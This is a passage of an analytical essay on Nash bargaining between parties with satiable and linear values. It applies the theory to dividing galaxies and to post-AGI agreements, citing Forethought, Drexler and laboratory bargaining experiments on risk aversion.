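(w + y) × ln(1 + y/w) = 1 − y.

If B already owns as much as the parties are dividing, it gets 45% of the disputed amount. If it owns only a hundredth as much, it gets 23%. B has the same utility function in both cases, but a rich B would at most double its holdings, and its utility is nearly linear over that range. A poor B could multiply its holdings about a hundredfold, and it settles for a smaller share because the first few doublings matter so much to it.

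The poorer party's share also brings it 69% of the gain it would get from all of the disputed resources, compared with 54% for the richer party. If B owned a single galaxy and bargained over 20 billion others, it would get 4.6% of them and 87% of the possible gain. Its share would still be more than 900 million galaxies, because logarithmic utility never levels off.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in the *Better Futures* series, describes a division of the reachable galaxies between two groups. Most of society holds common-sense values that a flourishing civilisation of modest size would largely fulfil, while a smaller group holds total utilitarian values. The common-sense group turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. The common-sense group gets only one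 galaxy in 20 billion, yet both groups get a future close to the best they could have hoped for.

Whether Nash's rule would lead to this division depends on the common-sense group's utility curve. If the group can use only the Milky Way, the rule gives it just the Milky Way. If its utility is the square root of its share, the rule gives it a third of all galaxies. Forethought's division, which gives it only the Milky Way, would then leave it 0.0007% fulfilled.

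Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a ceiling on value would have to be very low to match ordinary moral intuitions. In one of their examples, a flourishing society confined to the solar system is already at least halfway to the ceiling. They estimate that about 10^22 stars are within reach. If B has the exponential curve and one star system would half satisfy it, Nash's rule gives it about 73 star systems, which leaves it less than one part in 10^21 short of complete fulfilment. The whole Milky Way would be over a billion times more than the rule requires A to concede.

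Forethought adds that the groups might reach such an arrangement even if one were a much smaller minority, and the weighted Nash solution supports this. If the common-sense group outnumbers the utilitarians by 99 to 1 and has 99 times their bargaining weight, its share rises from about 73 star systems to about 79. If both groups had linear utility, the same weights would give the majority 99% of everything.

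Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses diminishing returns to argue that rapid growth could make conflict less attractive. His *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two actors with logarithmic utility and equal holdings who must divide an enlarged stock of resources. If the total grows by 50%, an actor that takes 90% of it gains almost two and a half times as much utility as one that takes half. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% instead of half increases the gain by only 8.5%, which would hardly be worth a fight that might destroy everything.

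Drexler's argument is much weaker if one party is aggregative and values resources linearly. After a thousandfold expansion, a linear party still gains 80% more from taking nine tenths than from taking half. Nash's rule would give the logarithmic party 15% of the new resources, and so 75% of what it would gain from having them all. Drexler's argument explains why the logarithmic party might accept these terms, but gives the linear party little reason to offer better ones.

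Drexler also points out that a logarithmic curve probably overstates how much people care about vast wealth. It treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people with $100,000 would want the first far more. If so, the value people place on wealth, judged from their present position, levels off faster than the logarithm, and a typical person would get a smaller share than 15% but more of what they want.

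The parties may also want different galaxies. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted online, proposes that "mundane" values, such as raising children and having parties, should get the resources near Earth, and that "exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, should get the distant ones. It estimates that giving mundane values 1% of the cosmos and exotic values the other 99% would be 99% as good for each as getting all of it.

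Its worked example relies on location instead of satiation. Both parties value resources linearly, but the mundane party values all the nearby resources 100 times as much as all the distant ones, and the exotic party does the reverse. If each starts with half of both kinds, both have 50% fulfilment. Under Nash's rule, the mundane party gets all the nearby resources and the exotic party gets all the distant ones, which raises both to 99%. A party with strong attachments to particular places can therefore do well even if its wants never level off.

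The essay gives its own proposal only a 5% chance of coming about, based on multiplying rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to the values for which they matter most (75%), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence (50%), that these values continue to call for different resources (45%), and that the division lasts (30%). One risk it raises is that alien civilisations might leave humanity with too little to satisfy even mundane values. But under the model it cites, by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, humanity would still have between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which would be too few only for wants that are already galactic in scale.

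### Why two aggregative parties gain little from trade

If A and its rival are both linear and value all galaxies alike, Nash's rule gives each of them half of the resources and so half of what it wants. Against a satiable rival with k = 1,000, A would get 99.3% of the resources. A's share therefore depends heavily on whether its rivals' values are satiable.

Two linear parties could do better than an even split if the same resources served both. Forethought imagines people who care only about bliss and others who care mainly about wisdom agreeing to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose a galaxy used this way gives each party a fraction h of the value it would give if used for that party alone. Using every galaxy this way gives each party a fulfilment of h, so the compromise is better than an even split only if h is above one half.

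Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many compromises would pass this test. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so most uses achieve less than half the value of the best. Two linear views would probably favor different and very specific uses, and a hybrid would probably fall well short of both. A total utilitarian who wants to produce happiness as efficiently as possible might regard a galaxy of happy, wise and sociable people as mostly wasted.

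Two parties with similar values may gain less from a deal with each other than with someone whose values differ more. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because no one can worship both gods in the same act.

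Satisfying the satiable parties would take few resources, and people with approximately linear preferences would compete for the remaining galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are ten times as common among these people as in the population as a whole. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would make up only 1% of those competing. The rest might want monuments to themselves, or galaxies as collector's items.

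### Wants that grow with wealth

B can be highly fulfilled by a small share only if its wants level off well before it holds everything. With k = 5, B would need 14% of the cosmos to be half satisfied, and it is 78% fulfilled under Nash's rule. A party with a cap at 80% of the resources does even worse.

People who seem satiable today may turn out to have linear preferences that they can't yet afford to act on. Forethought expects very rich people to spend most of any further resources on whatever they tire of most slowly, which might be altruism, thousands of extra years of bliss, or copies of themselves. Billionaires' spending is weak evidence that most of them still have uses for their money besides giving it away. Forethought estimates their total wealth at $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that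 income.

The timing of the bargain matters. Forethought notes that people with quasilinear utility, who have some wants that are soon satisfied and others that are linear, might get most of what they want from Nash bargaining today, but would be harder to satisfy once they were rich. Suppose 90% of B's maximum utility comes from a tiny holding, and the remaining 10% rises in proportion to its share of the cosmos. If B starts with nothing, Nash's rule gives it only the tiny holding, and so 90% of its maximum utility. If B already owns that holding, only its linear wants are at stake, and it gets half of everything else. B's utility then rises from 90% to 95% of the maximum, while A loses half of the cosmos.

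Comparative wants may not level off either. Someone who wants to be richer than a neighbour needs more whenever the neighbour gets more. Drexler thinks that great abundance would ease some of this rivalry, because everyone could live well even if wealth were unequal, but he sees the desire for power over others as a continuing problem. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that rivals for status would compete more for scarce, expensive places near Earth than for cheap, distant stars. They would also have a reason to agree to limit the contest, since it harms both sides and may leave their ranking unchanged.

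### Objections to how the other party uses its share

So far B has been indifferent to what happens in A's galaxies. Suppose instead that A does something there that B abhors, and that once B has a tiny holding, its utility is 1 minus h times A's share. If h is 0.3, Nash's rule still gives B only its tiny holding, and B's fulfilment drops from nearly 100% to 70%. If h is 0.8, B gets 37.5% of the resources, most of which it uses only to keep them from A, and its fulfilment is 50%.

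A may lose much less by promising to end the offending practice than by giving up territory. If keeping the promise reduced A's output by 2%, A would keep 98% of its utility, and B could keep its tiny holding and be almost completely fulfilled. The product of utilities would be 0.98, compared with 0.31 for the division in which B holds galaxies to keep them out of A's hands. Forethought expects deals like this to benefit digital minds. Even if most people cared little about such minds, a minority that did care could offer resources in exchange for better treatment, provided that the improvement required little.

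The trade fails when B objects to what A wants most. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* describes one person who sees wild nature as an immense store of suffering and another who would find life in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. Each thinks the other's utopia would make the universe worse. The essay's author replies that such conflicts seem rare, and that people deeply troubled by suffering in nature tend to care more about the distant galaxies. But the author concedes that some religious groups want incompatible things on the same sacred site, and dividing the stars would not settle their dispute.

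Moral views can also be satiable in goods without being satiable in bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two ways of capping value. A joint view subtracts total bads from total goods and then applies the ceiling to the result. A separate view applies one curve to the goods and another to the bads, then adds the results. Suppose a separate view treats goods and bads symmetrically, and one star system of flourishing people is at least halfway to the ceiling. One star system of misery is then at least halfway to the greatest possible disvalue. If a civilisation filled one of the 10^22 star systems with bad lives and all the rest with good lives, it would achieve less than half of the possible value.

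Holding 73 star systems of its own gives a party with these values little security. It would have to police A's entire territory, and a failure rate of one in 10^22 would be about as bad for it as losing its own utopia. If bads have no limit, as Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, neither does the potential loss. Under a joint view, large amounts of good can outweigh some bad. But that view is peculiar in that, when goods and bads almost cancel across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system can turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly ideal one.

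### Threats

If B has much to lose and little left to gain, A can exploit this by threatening to make disagreement worse for B. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives up resources.

The exponential curve shows how much this could matter. Let B have k = 100, and suppose A can credibly threaten to lower B's utility to −t if they fail to agree, at no cost to itself. The condition for the Nash solution becomes

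e^(ky) = (1 + k(1 − y)) / (1 + t).

Without a threat, B gets 4.6% of the resources and 99% fulfilment. If the threatened outcome is as bad as complete fulfilment is good (t = 1), B gets 3.9% and 98%. If it is nine times as bad (t = 9), B's fulfilment is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad (t = 99), B gets about 0.01% of the resources and 1% fulfilment. The floor of 50% depended on a disagreement point of zero. A party whose goods are satiable but whose bads are unlimited could lose nearly everything it wanted without the other side acting on the threat.

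Threats that are carried out do further damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If bads weigh no more than goods, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good done with the other 99%. They therefore think preventing such threats is worth a substantial sacrifice. If prevention succeeded, they would expect trade to bring most of the bounded views they consider close to their ideal, and only the linear ones to fall short. But they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every threat that destroys value, and they suspect it would be very hard to draw an objective line that covered them all.

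## Where the result fails, in theory and in experiments

The theorem that a more risk-averse party gets less applies when two expected-utility maximisers divide resources by an agreement that involves no chance. Under other conditions, greater risk aversion can leave a party's share unchanged or raise it. Some of these exceptions matter for satiable values, while others concern only a dislike of gambling. In the laboratory, more cautious people tend to get less, but the differences are much smaller than Nash's solution predicts.

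### Agreements that are themselves gambles

Suppose the only agreements open to A and B are lotteries in which the winner gets all the resources. If they fail to agree, each gets 10% and their conflict destroys the rest. When both have linear utility, each gets a 50% chance of winning. If B has square-root utility, its fallback is worth 0.32 on a scale where all the resources are worth 1. With a probability q of winning, B gains q − 0.32 from the agreement and A gains 0.9 − q. The product of these gains is largest at q = 0.61, so risk aversion raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 61%. If the parties could agree on a sure division, the same change in B's utility would lower its share from 50% to 44%.

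Roth and Rothblum's explanation is that B would be worse off losing the lottery than failing to agree, so the more it dislikes that risk, the better the odds A must offer. The effect depends on what each party gets if they disagree. If both would get nothing, losing is no worse than disagreeing, and each gets a 50% chance of winning whatever the shape of its utility curve.

A party with satiable values can do especially well when bargaining over a lottery. Suppose B has the exponential curve with k = 100 and each party's fallback is 0.69% of the resources, which would half satisfy B. B has little reason to gamble its fallback, so Nash's solution gives it a 75% chance of winning everything. But both parties would much prefer a sure division. B would then get about 5% of the resources and be 99.5% fulfilled, while A would keep about 95% instead of having a one-in-four chance of everything.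 B therefore has this advantage only if something prevents a division, as might happen if the parties were gambling over who will control the future.

The parties may also be able to share a risk. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, identify two effects on A when B becomes more risk averse. B's bargaining position weakens, which helps A. But the amount worth bargaining over may also change, because a more cautious B places less value on both a risky agreement and a risky fallback. If the agreement is much riskier than B's fallback, that amount shrinks, and A can lose more from this than it gains from B's weaker position.

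For example, suppose a joint project yields 1 unit on average with a variance of 1, and the two parties, A and B, get nothing if they fail to agree. Both have exponential utility, and A's coefficient of risk aversion is 2. If B's coefficient rises from 1 to 2, the certainty equivalent of A's portion falls from 0.31 to 0.25. If the project yielded exactly 1 unit, the same change in B would raise A's portion from 0.45 to 0.50.

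This exception disappears when A is linear. A linear party doesn't mind risk, so it can bear all of it and guarantee B a fixed amount. B's risk aversion then weakens B's bargaining position but doesn't reduce the value of the agreement. An aggregative A could insure a satiable B in this way. Li and colleagues find that insurers in general do better when they bargain with more risk-averse clients, even if the insurers are risk averse themselves.

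### Aversion to breakdown and aversion to other risks

The theorem assumes that one party is more averse than the other to every risk. Rausser and Simon show that the result can reverse if this assumption does not cover a few very bad outcomes.

Party A, whose utility is linear in resources, might bargain with either B or C. C has square-root utility. B has the mixed wants of an earlier example, getting 90% of its maximum utility from a tiny holding and the rest in proportion to its share. C is more cautious than B about any gamble between outcomes above that tiny holding. For instance, C finds a coin toss between 20% and 80% of the resources as good as a sure 45%, while B finds it as good as a sure 50%. Yet C would get a third of the resources in a bargain with A, while B would get only its tiny holding.

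The reason is B's greater fear of ruin. To give up a coin toss between everything and nothing, C would want at least a quarter of the resources, whereas B would accept little more than half of its tiny holding. Rausser and Simon describe the weaker bargainer in their example as desperate for an agreement but almost indifferent about which one, a description that also fits a party with satiable values and no fallback well.

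They prove that examples like this exist however small the range of excluded outcomes. For any bargainer and any threshold above zero, there is another bargainer who is more averse to all gambles above that threshold and still gets more against every opponent. If the threshold is zero, the comparison covers every gamble, so the theorem applies and the more risk-averse bargainer must get less.

Rausser and Simon offer two interpretations of this sudden jump. Economists may have given the theorem too much weight, since a tiny change in its assumptions overturns it. Alternatively, aversion to gambles that could end in breakdown may be a different trait from aversion to gambles among agreements, even though both count as risk aversion. The second interpretation fits the cosmic case better, because B's bargaining position depends on how much its first few star systems matter to it, and we can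 learn almost nothing about that from its attitude to gambles between 10 and 15 billion galaxies.

Rausser and Simon also show how much of the utility curve we need to know. Suppose a party with linear utility would get half of the resources when bargaining with A. To show that a different party would get less, we only need to show that it is more averse to gambles whose outcomes all lie between nothing and one half, whatever its attitude to larger shares. So Bostrom's choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of a hundred is an informative question to put to a future bargainer, since the gamble could leave it with nothing.

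### Caution without satiety

In 1987, the economist Menahem Yaari proposed an alternative to expected utility theory that separates a party's dislike of gambling from the value it places on extra resources. In his dual theory, the value of an amount is proportional to its size, and caution is represented by adjusting the probabilities. If a party has a probability p of getting an amount x and otherwise gets nothing, the gamble is worth g(p) × x, where g rises from 0 to 1 as p does.

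A cautious party might have g(p) = p². It would find a 50% chance of all the resources as good as a sure 25%, like a party with square-root utility. But it would still regard two galaxies as exactly twice as good as one.

Volij and Winter worked out Nash's solution for parties of this kind. Such parties value a share y received with certainty at y, because g(1) = 1, and cautious parties gain nothing by adding lotteries to the possible agreements. They therefore face the same bargaining problem as two linear parties, and each gets half, however cautious either of them is. The same holds in the alternating-offers game if the parties are equally patient and only impatience drives them to agree, because neither an offer nor a delay exposes them to any risk.

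Caution does lower B's share when each refusal might end the talks for good. Let r be the probability that the talks continue after a refusal. If B has g(p) = p², it values a share y after t refusals at r^(2t) × y. This ranks every combination of share and delay in the same order as r^t × √y, so B bargains as if it had square-root utility. Against a linear A, B's share approaches one third as the risk of breakdown per refusal becomes small.

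Rank-dependent utility, a more general approach, allows a party to have both a curved utility function and a cautious attitude to probabilities. If a probability p of getting a share y is worth p² × √y to B, both traits weaken B when talks might break down. The table shows the share B gets when A has linear utility and is neutral about risk. In the column for impatience, both parties discount utility at the same rate.

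| B's values and attitude to risk | B's share when impatience drives the talks | B's share when breakdown threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear values, no caution | 50% | 50% |
| Linear values, cautious (p²) | 50% | 33.3% |
| Diminishing value (√y), no caution | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Diminishing value and caution | 33.3% | 20% |

Diminishing value lowers B's share in both columns, while caution lowers it only when negotiations might break down. A party with satiable values therefore can't avoid a smaller share just by being less cautious.

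The distinction also affects how much B loses by getting the smaller share. A third of the resources gives 58% fulfilment to a party with square-root utility, but only 33% to one that values every galaxy equally and merely dislikes risk. The point that satiable parties may lose little of what they want therefore doesn't apply to parties that are only cautious.

The dual theory reverses the usual result for parties who enjoy gambling. Suppose A is neutral about risk and B has g(p) = √p, so that it overvalues long shots. The two will agree on a lottery for all the resources, since B likes lotteries and A doesn't mind them. The product of their utilities, √p × (1 − p), is largest when B's chance of winning is one third. If B liked gambling less, it would get better odds, up to 50%. B's taste for gambling makes any given chance worth more to it, so Nash's rule gives it a smaller chance, much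 as the rule gives fewer resources to a party that needs less.

Volij and Winter leave it to experiments to determine whether the dual theory describes bargainers better than expected utility theory does. They note that the economists Zvi Safra and Itzhak Zilcha found no general rule for a wider class of alternatives to expected utility. In one of Safra and Zilcha's examples, a party is harmed when its opponent becomes more risk averse.

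### Opponents of unknown caution

In the models above, each party knows its opponent's attitude to risk. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies parties who know only how attitudes to risk are distributed among their possible opponents. Two parties each demand the same share, more than half, of an income that begins only when one of them concedes. Either can concede at any time, but the longer they hold out, the less income remains.

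Osborne's bargainers all rank riskless outcomes the same way and differ only in how cautious they are. The more cautious ones concede earlier, so it seems everyone should want a cautious opponent. This is true if all the bargainers come from a single population. If some of them become more cautious, the less cautious ones gain because their opponents now tend to concede sooner.

The opposite happens if each member of population A meets someone from a separate population B. A party holds out only if its opponent is likely enough to concede soon. If each side demands two thirds, a party with linear utility needs 1% of its opponents to concede in each hundredth of the available time to hold out at the outset, while a party with square-root utility needs about 1.2%.

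If the members of B become more cautious, members of A must concede faster in equilibrium, or no one in B would be willing to wait. The members of A still holding out at any later moment are then bolder, and will wait even when B concedes slowly. B therefore concedes more slowly, and members of A are worse off than before. Osborne concludes that an opponent's caution can help or harm a bargainer, depending on the precise structure of the negotiation. Because his bargainers value riskless outcomes identically, this conclusion concerns caution and not satiety.

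The result can fail in the alternating-offers game even when both parties maximise expected utility and neither has private information. In *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008) solved the game for a broad family of utility functions, including the power, logarithmic and exponential curves, and found that risk aversion may raise a bargainer's payoff.

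This can happen when delay also ties up what a party already owns. Suppose A's utility is linear, B's is the square root of its total holdings, the two are equally patient, and B can't use its existing holdings until the talks end. If B owns nothing beforehand, it gets one third of the disputed resources. If it owns an amount equal to a quarter of them, it gets only one sixth.

The richer B is less risk averse. It would value a coin toss for all the disputed resources as much as a certain 40% of them, while the poorer B would value it as much as a certain 25%. But the richer B loses more by waiting, because each round of talks also delays its use of what it already owns. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, existing wealth strengthened B because B would keep it whether or not the parties agreed. So a satiable party that already owns most of what it needs is in a strong position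 if it can use its holdings during the dispute, and may be in a weak one if it can't.

### Lottery tickets and focal points

To test the theorem, researchers need to know each bargainer's attitude to risk, which is hard to observe outside a laboratory. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, suggests that experimenters can either measure these attitudes directly or design a game in which they shouldn't matter.

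In games designed so that attitudes to risk shouldn't matter, two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes may differ. Since a player either wins the prize or doesn't, expected utility rises in proportion to the number of tickets, whatever the shape of the player's utility curve. Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets, even if one prize is much larger.

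When the players knew only their own prizes, they agreed on close to 50 tickets each. When both players knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements clustered around two divisions, the even split and the one that gave both players the same average winnings. In one experiment with prizes of $20 and $5, equal average winnings meant 20 tickets for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other. Agreements clustered around this 20-80 division only when the player with the $5 prize knew about the $20 prize.

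Economists call such conspicuous solutions focal points. When the experimenters expressed the prizes in units of an artificial commodity, the information didn't have the same effect as information about money. Roth takes this as evidence of a social influence, perhaps the players' shared ideas about which demands are credible. Knowledge of the prizes also affected whether players reached an agreement. Talks failed most often, in 33% of cases, when only the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes and that player didn't know the other lacked this information.

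Nash's theory can't explain why the size of the prizes mattered, because it doesn't compare one person's gains with another's. The players evidently did compare them. If parties dividing the galaxies were similarly drawn to equal numbers, a satiable party would get far more than Nash's rule gives it.

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested the effects of risk aversion in three experiments. They measured the players' attitudes to risk and let them bargain freely over lotteries until a deadline. Pairs that had not agreed by then received the disagreement payoffs. The results modestly supported the theory's predictions, but they found that focal points mattered more than risk aversion for the sums involved.

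Volij and Winter point out that the deadline made these games resemble bargaining under a risk of breakdown, because a player who refuses an offer near the end may run out of time to make another. Both expected utility theory and the dual theory predict that cautious players do worse then, so the results can't show which theory is right.

### The size of the effect

In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (2014), Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl had 48 students at Maastricht University bargain in pairs for ten rounds. The sum to be divided averaged €20, but in most rounds the players learned the actual sum only after they had agreed. One player received a fixed payment, and the other, the residual claimant, kept whatever was left. The pair had four minutes to agree on the fixed payment, and both got nothing if they failed.

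After the bargaining, the researchers asked each student for certainty equivalents of six lotteries and used the answers to estimate the student's risk aversion. The sums in each row of the table were equally likely.

| Possible sums | Average agreed fixed payment | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% |
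| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% |

The theorem applies most directly to the rounds with a certain €20, where nearly all agreements were even splits. Across all the rounds, risk aversion affected both players in the predicted direction. Fixed-payment recipients with square-root utility got about €1 less than those with linear utility, and claimants with square-root utility conceded about €0.50 more than those with linear utility. For a certain €20, Nash's solution predicts a difference of €3.33 in both comparisons.

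These differences probably reflect a dislike of risk more than satiety, since few students run out of uses for money between €0 and €20. An experiment on satiety would need a prize that some players wanted only in limited amounts.

The claimants also received some compensation for bearing the risk, as theory predicts. If both players have square-root utility and the sum is equally likely to be €12 or €28, Nash's solution lowers the fixed payment from €10 to €8.40. The claimant's risky income then averages €11.60 and is worth as much to the claimant as a certain €10. The claimant holds out for better terms because an extra euro matters more to it if the sum turns out to be small.

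In theory, claimants who are more risk averse than their opponents should tend to gain overall from bargaining over a risky sum. In the experiment, the less risk-averse claimants gained instead. Risk raised the certainty equivalent of their agreements by about €0.63, but had no significant effect for the more risk-averse claimants. Embrey and colleagues suggest that players who couldn't observe a claimant's attitude to risk offered enough to compensate an average claimant. Less risk-averse claimants would then get more than they needed to make up for the risk, and more risk-averse claimants would get too little. A very risk-averse party might also be undercompensated in a larger bargain if its opponent couldn't tell how risk averse it was.

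In further sessions, the claimants could choose between two sets of possible sums before bargaining. They chose the safer set about two thirds of the time. The less risk-averse claimants were more willing to choose the riskier set, which fits the pattern of gains in the main experiment but not the theory.

The small effects may be part of a more general pattern. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, call it a recurring puzzle that people in bargaining experiments make too little use of strong positions. In their experiment, players earned their fallbacks. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was worth more than half the total, so an even split would have left that player worse off than no agreement. Players still responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts.

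Beliefs about what happens after a breakdown can also hide the effect of risk aversion. Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* gives the example of a bargainer who will get 100 or 200 with equal probability if talks fail. With square-root utility, the lowest settlement this person would accept is about 146. But if the person believes the chance of getting 200 is 54%, that minimum rises to about 150, the same as for someone with linear utility and accurate beliefs.

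Dickinson measured both risk aversion and optimism to separate their effects. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of ten pairs, then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds and stated what they expected to get if they failed to agree. The average participant was risk averse but optimistic, and optimism had the stronger effect. Optimists took more aggressive final positions and failed to agree more often. Risk aversion had no statistically significant effect on how often talks failed, though some evidence suggested that it led to less aggressive positions and lower payoffs. A satiable party that overestimated its prospects after a breakdown might therefore hold out for more than Nash's rule would give it, and risk losing the small share that could have satisfied it.

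## Deals made while the outcome is still uncertain

If talks over the long-term future failed, the parties might race for control, and each might end up with almost everything or almost nothing. Each party's fallback is then the value it places on that gamble. A party that gains little from winning everything cares more about avoiding the loss, so it places little value on the gamble and bargains from a weak position. Roth and Rothblum's exception, in which risk aversion can help a bargainer, doesn't apply here because the agreement itself can be free of risk. Li and colleagues prove that with risk-free agreements, and for a broad family of utility functions, greater risk aversion on one side always benefits the other, even if the fallback is a gamble.

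### The certainty equivalent of a contest

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses agreements people might make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would greatly speed up technological progress. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

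Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so their utility is the base-10 logarithm of their resources. Winning leaves a power with all 10,000 units, for a utility of 4, and losing leaves it with 1 unit, for a utility of 0. With even odds, the contest has an expected utility of 2, the same as a sure 100 units. If they agree to take 5,000 units each, both get fifty times that amount. Each would prefer any division that gave it more than 1% of the total over the contest.

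Forethought gives both powers the same utility function. Suppose instead that A is linear and only B is logarithmic. A values the contest at about 5,000 units and B still values it at 100. If B gets y units, the Nash solution maximises

(10,000 − y − 5,000.5) × (log₁₀ y − 2),

which gives B about 1,380 units and A about 8,620.

Most of B's shortfall from an even split arises because B values the contest at only 100 units, which gives it a weak fallback. A party with linear utility and the same fallback would get about 2,550 units, so the weaker fallback accounts for about 2,450 of the 3,620 units B loses. The curvature of B's utility above the fallback accounts for the rest. B still gains a lot from the deal. On a scale where 1 unit gives B a utility of 0% and all 10,000 give it 100%, B's average utility is 50% from the contest and 78% from the deal. A's utility rises from 50% to 86%. Two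 powers with linear utility would have no reason to make a deal here, because the contest destroys almost nothing.

B does badly even when it is the likely winner:

| B's chance of winning the contest | Sure amount that B finds as good as the contest | B's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 units | 1.9% |
| 50% | 100 units | 13.8% |
| 90% | 3,981 units | 62% |

These figures assume that A knows how B regards the contest. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) covers the case where each side knows only its own fallback. If the two fallbacks are independent of each other, no procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement can make a party's expected utility depend on the value of its fallback. So a procedure that exploited B's fear of the contest would have to waste some of the possible gains, for instance by letting some talks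 fail.

### Why waiting is costly

Forethought measures the gain from a deal by subtracting both sides' certainty equivalents from the total resources. For two powers with logarithmic utility, this surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 if that chance is 99%. In the last case, the stronger side would refuse anything below 91% of the resources.

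The expected surplus from a deal falls as the parties learn more about the outcome. If both use their information well, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, so today's odds are the average of tomorrow's possible odds. Because the surplus is a concave function of the odds, spreading the odds out lowers the expected surplus, just as spreading out a party's possible wealth lowers its expected utility when that utility is concave.

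The stronger side may still want to wait. Suppose that the United States has an 80% chance of winning and that the two powers will split whatever surplus exists when they make a deal. A deal today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, the United States' chance of winning is equally likely to move to 60% or to 100%, which would give it either 5,106 units or everything. With logarithmic utility, the United States values that gamble as much as a certain 7,145 units. China would get either 4,894 units or 1 unit, which it values only as much as a certain 70. China could therefore offer the United States 8,000 units today, and both would prefer this to waiting. Forethought concludes that an early deal is possible at any odds short of certainty if the weaker side gives up enough.

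### Insurance between the two kinds of values

Parties can also gain from a deal when neither threatens the other and they are unsure only about how much there will be to own. In another of Forethought's examples, Beth agrees to pay Bill if private owners get to claim resources in space by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they don't. Bill values such resources more linearly than Beth does, so he gains by owning more of space on average, and she gains by facing less risk.

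The paper works through a similar deal between A, whose utility is linear in resources, and B, whose utility is logarithmic. The world is equally likely to turn out rich, with 100 units for each party, or poor, with 10 units for each. A values this prospect at its average, 55 units, while B values it the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units, its certainty equivalent. They agree that B will give A 30 units if the world is rich and A will give B 8 units if it is poor. The deal raises A's average to 66 units and B's certainty equivalent to 35.5.

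Nash's rule goes a little further. A gives up all 10 of its units in the poor world and receives 31.5 in the rich one. This raises B's certainty equivalent to 37 and leaves A with an average of 65.8.

Satiable values make the exchange much more favourable. Suppose B needs 15 units and has no use for more. Without a deal, it is fully satisfied in the rich world but two thirds satisfied in the poor one. Under Nash's rule, B gives A 85 units in the rich world in return for 5 in the poor one. B is then fully satisfied in either world, and A's average holdings rise from 55 units to 95. If they waited to make a deal and the world turned out rich, B would have 85 units it couldn't use, but A would have nothing to offer for them. If the world turned out poor, A would have no reason to give up 5 units.

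The more risk-averse B is, the worse the terms it gets. Suppose A has enough other wealth to guarantee B the same amount in both worlds. If B has square-root utility, Nash's rule gives it a sure 49.1 units, so B pays 50.9 in the rich world and receives 39.1 in the poor one. If B has logarithmic utility, which is more risk-averse, it gets a sure 42.5, paying 57.5 and receiving 32.5. Li and colleagues credit Kihlstrom and Roth (1982) with the general result that a more risk-averse client who bargains with a risk-neutral insurer pays a higher premium for less cover.

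### Tom, Eve and the deals that nobody made

In 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only about 10^120 computations. Otherwise it can support a far larger number, equal to a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe has the smaller capacity, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it has the larger one.

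Tom loses $450,000 on average, but he wants money to make a good future more likely, and a good future is worth far more in a vast universe. If each dollar raises the chance of a good future by the same amount whether the universe is small or vast, the deal benefits him as long as the vast universe could hold more than ten times as much value as the small one. Eve's wants don't grow with the universe, so she is glad to give up a smaller sum if it is vast in exchange for a larger sum if it is small.

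Forethought shows how much a party like Tom could gain. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the stakes are high, meaning that resources can do 100 times as much moral good as usual. Ben values resources equally whether the stakes are high or ordinary, and each of them will have 50 units either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the stakes are high, in return for 6 of hers if they are ordinary. His expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, and her expected moral impact nearly doubles. Ava can't do much better than this with one equally rich partner, because Ben has only 50 units to trade. In a large market, she could multiply her impact by almost ten. However high the stakes, the limit is ten, the inverse of the 10% probability.

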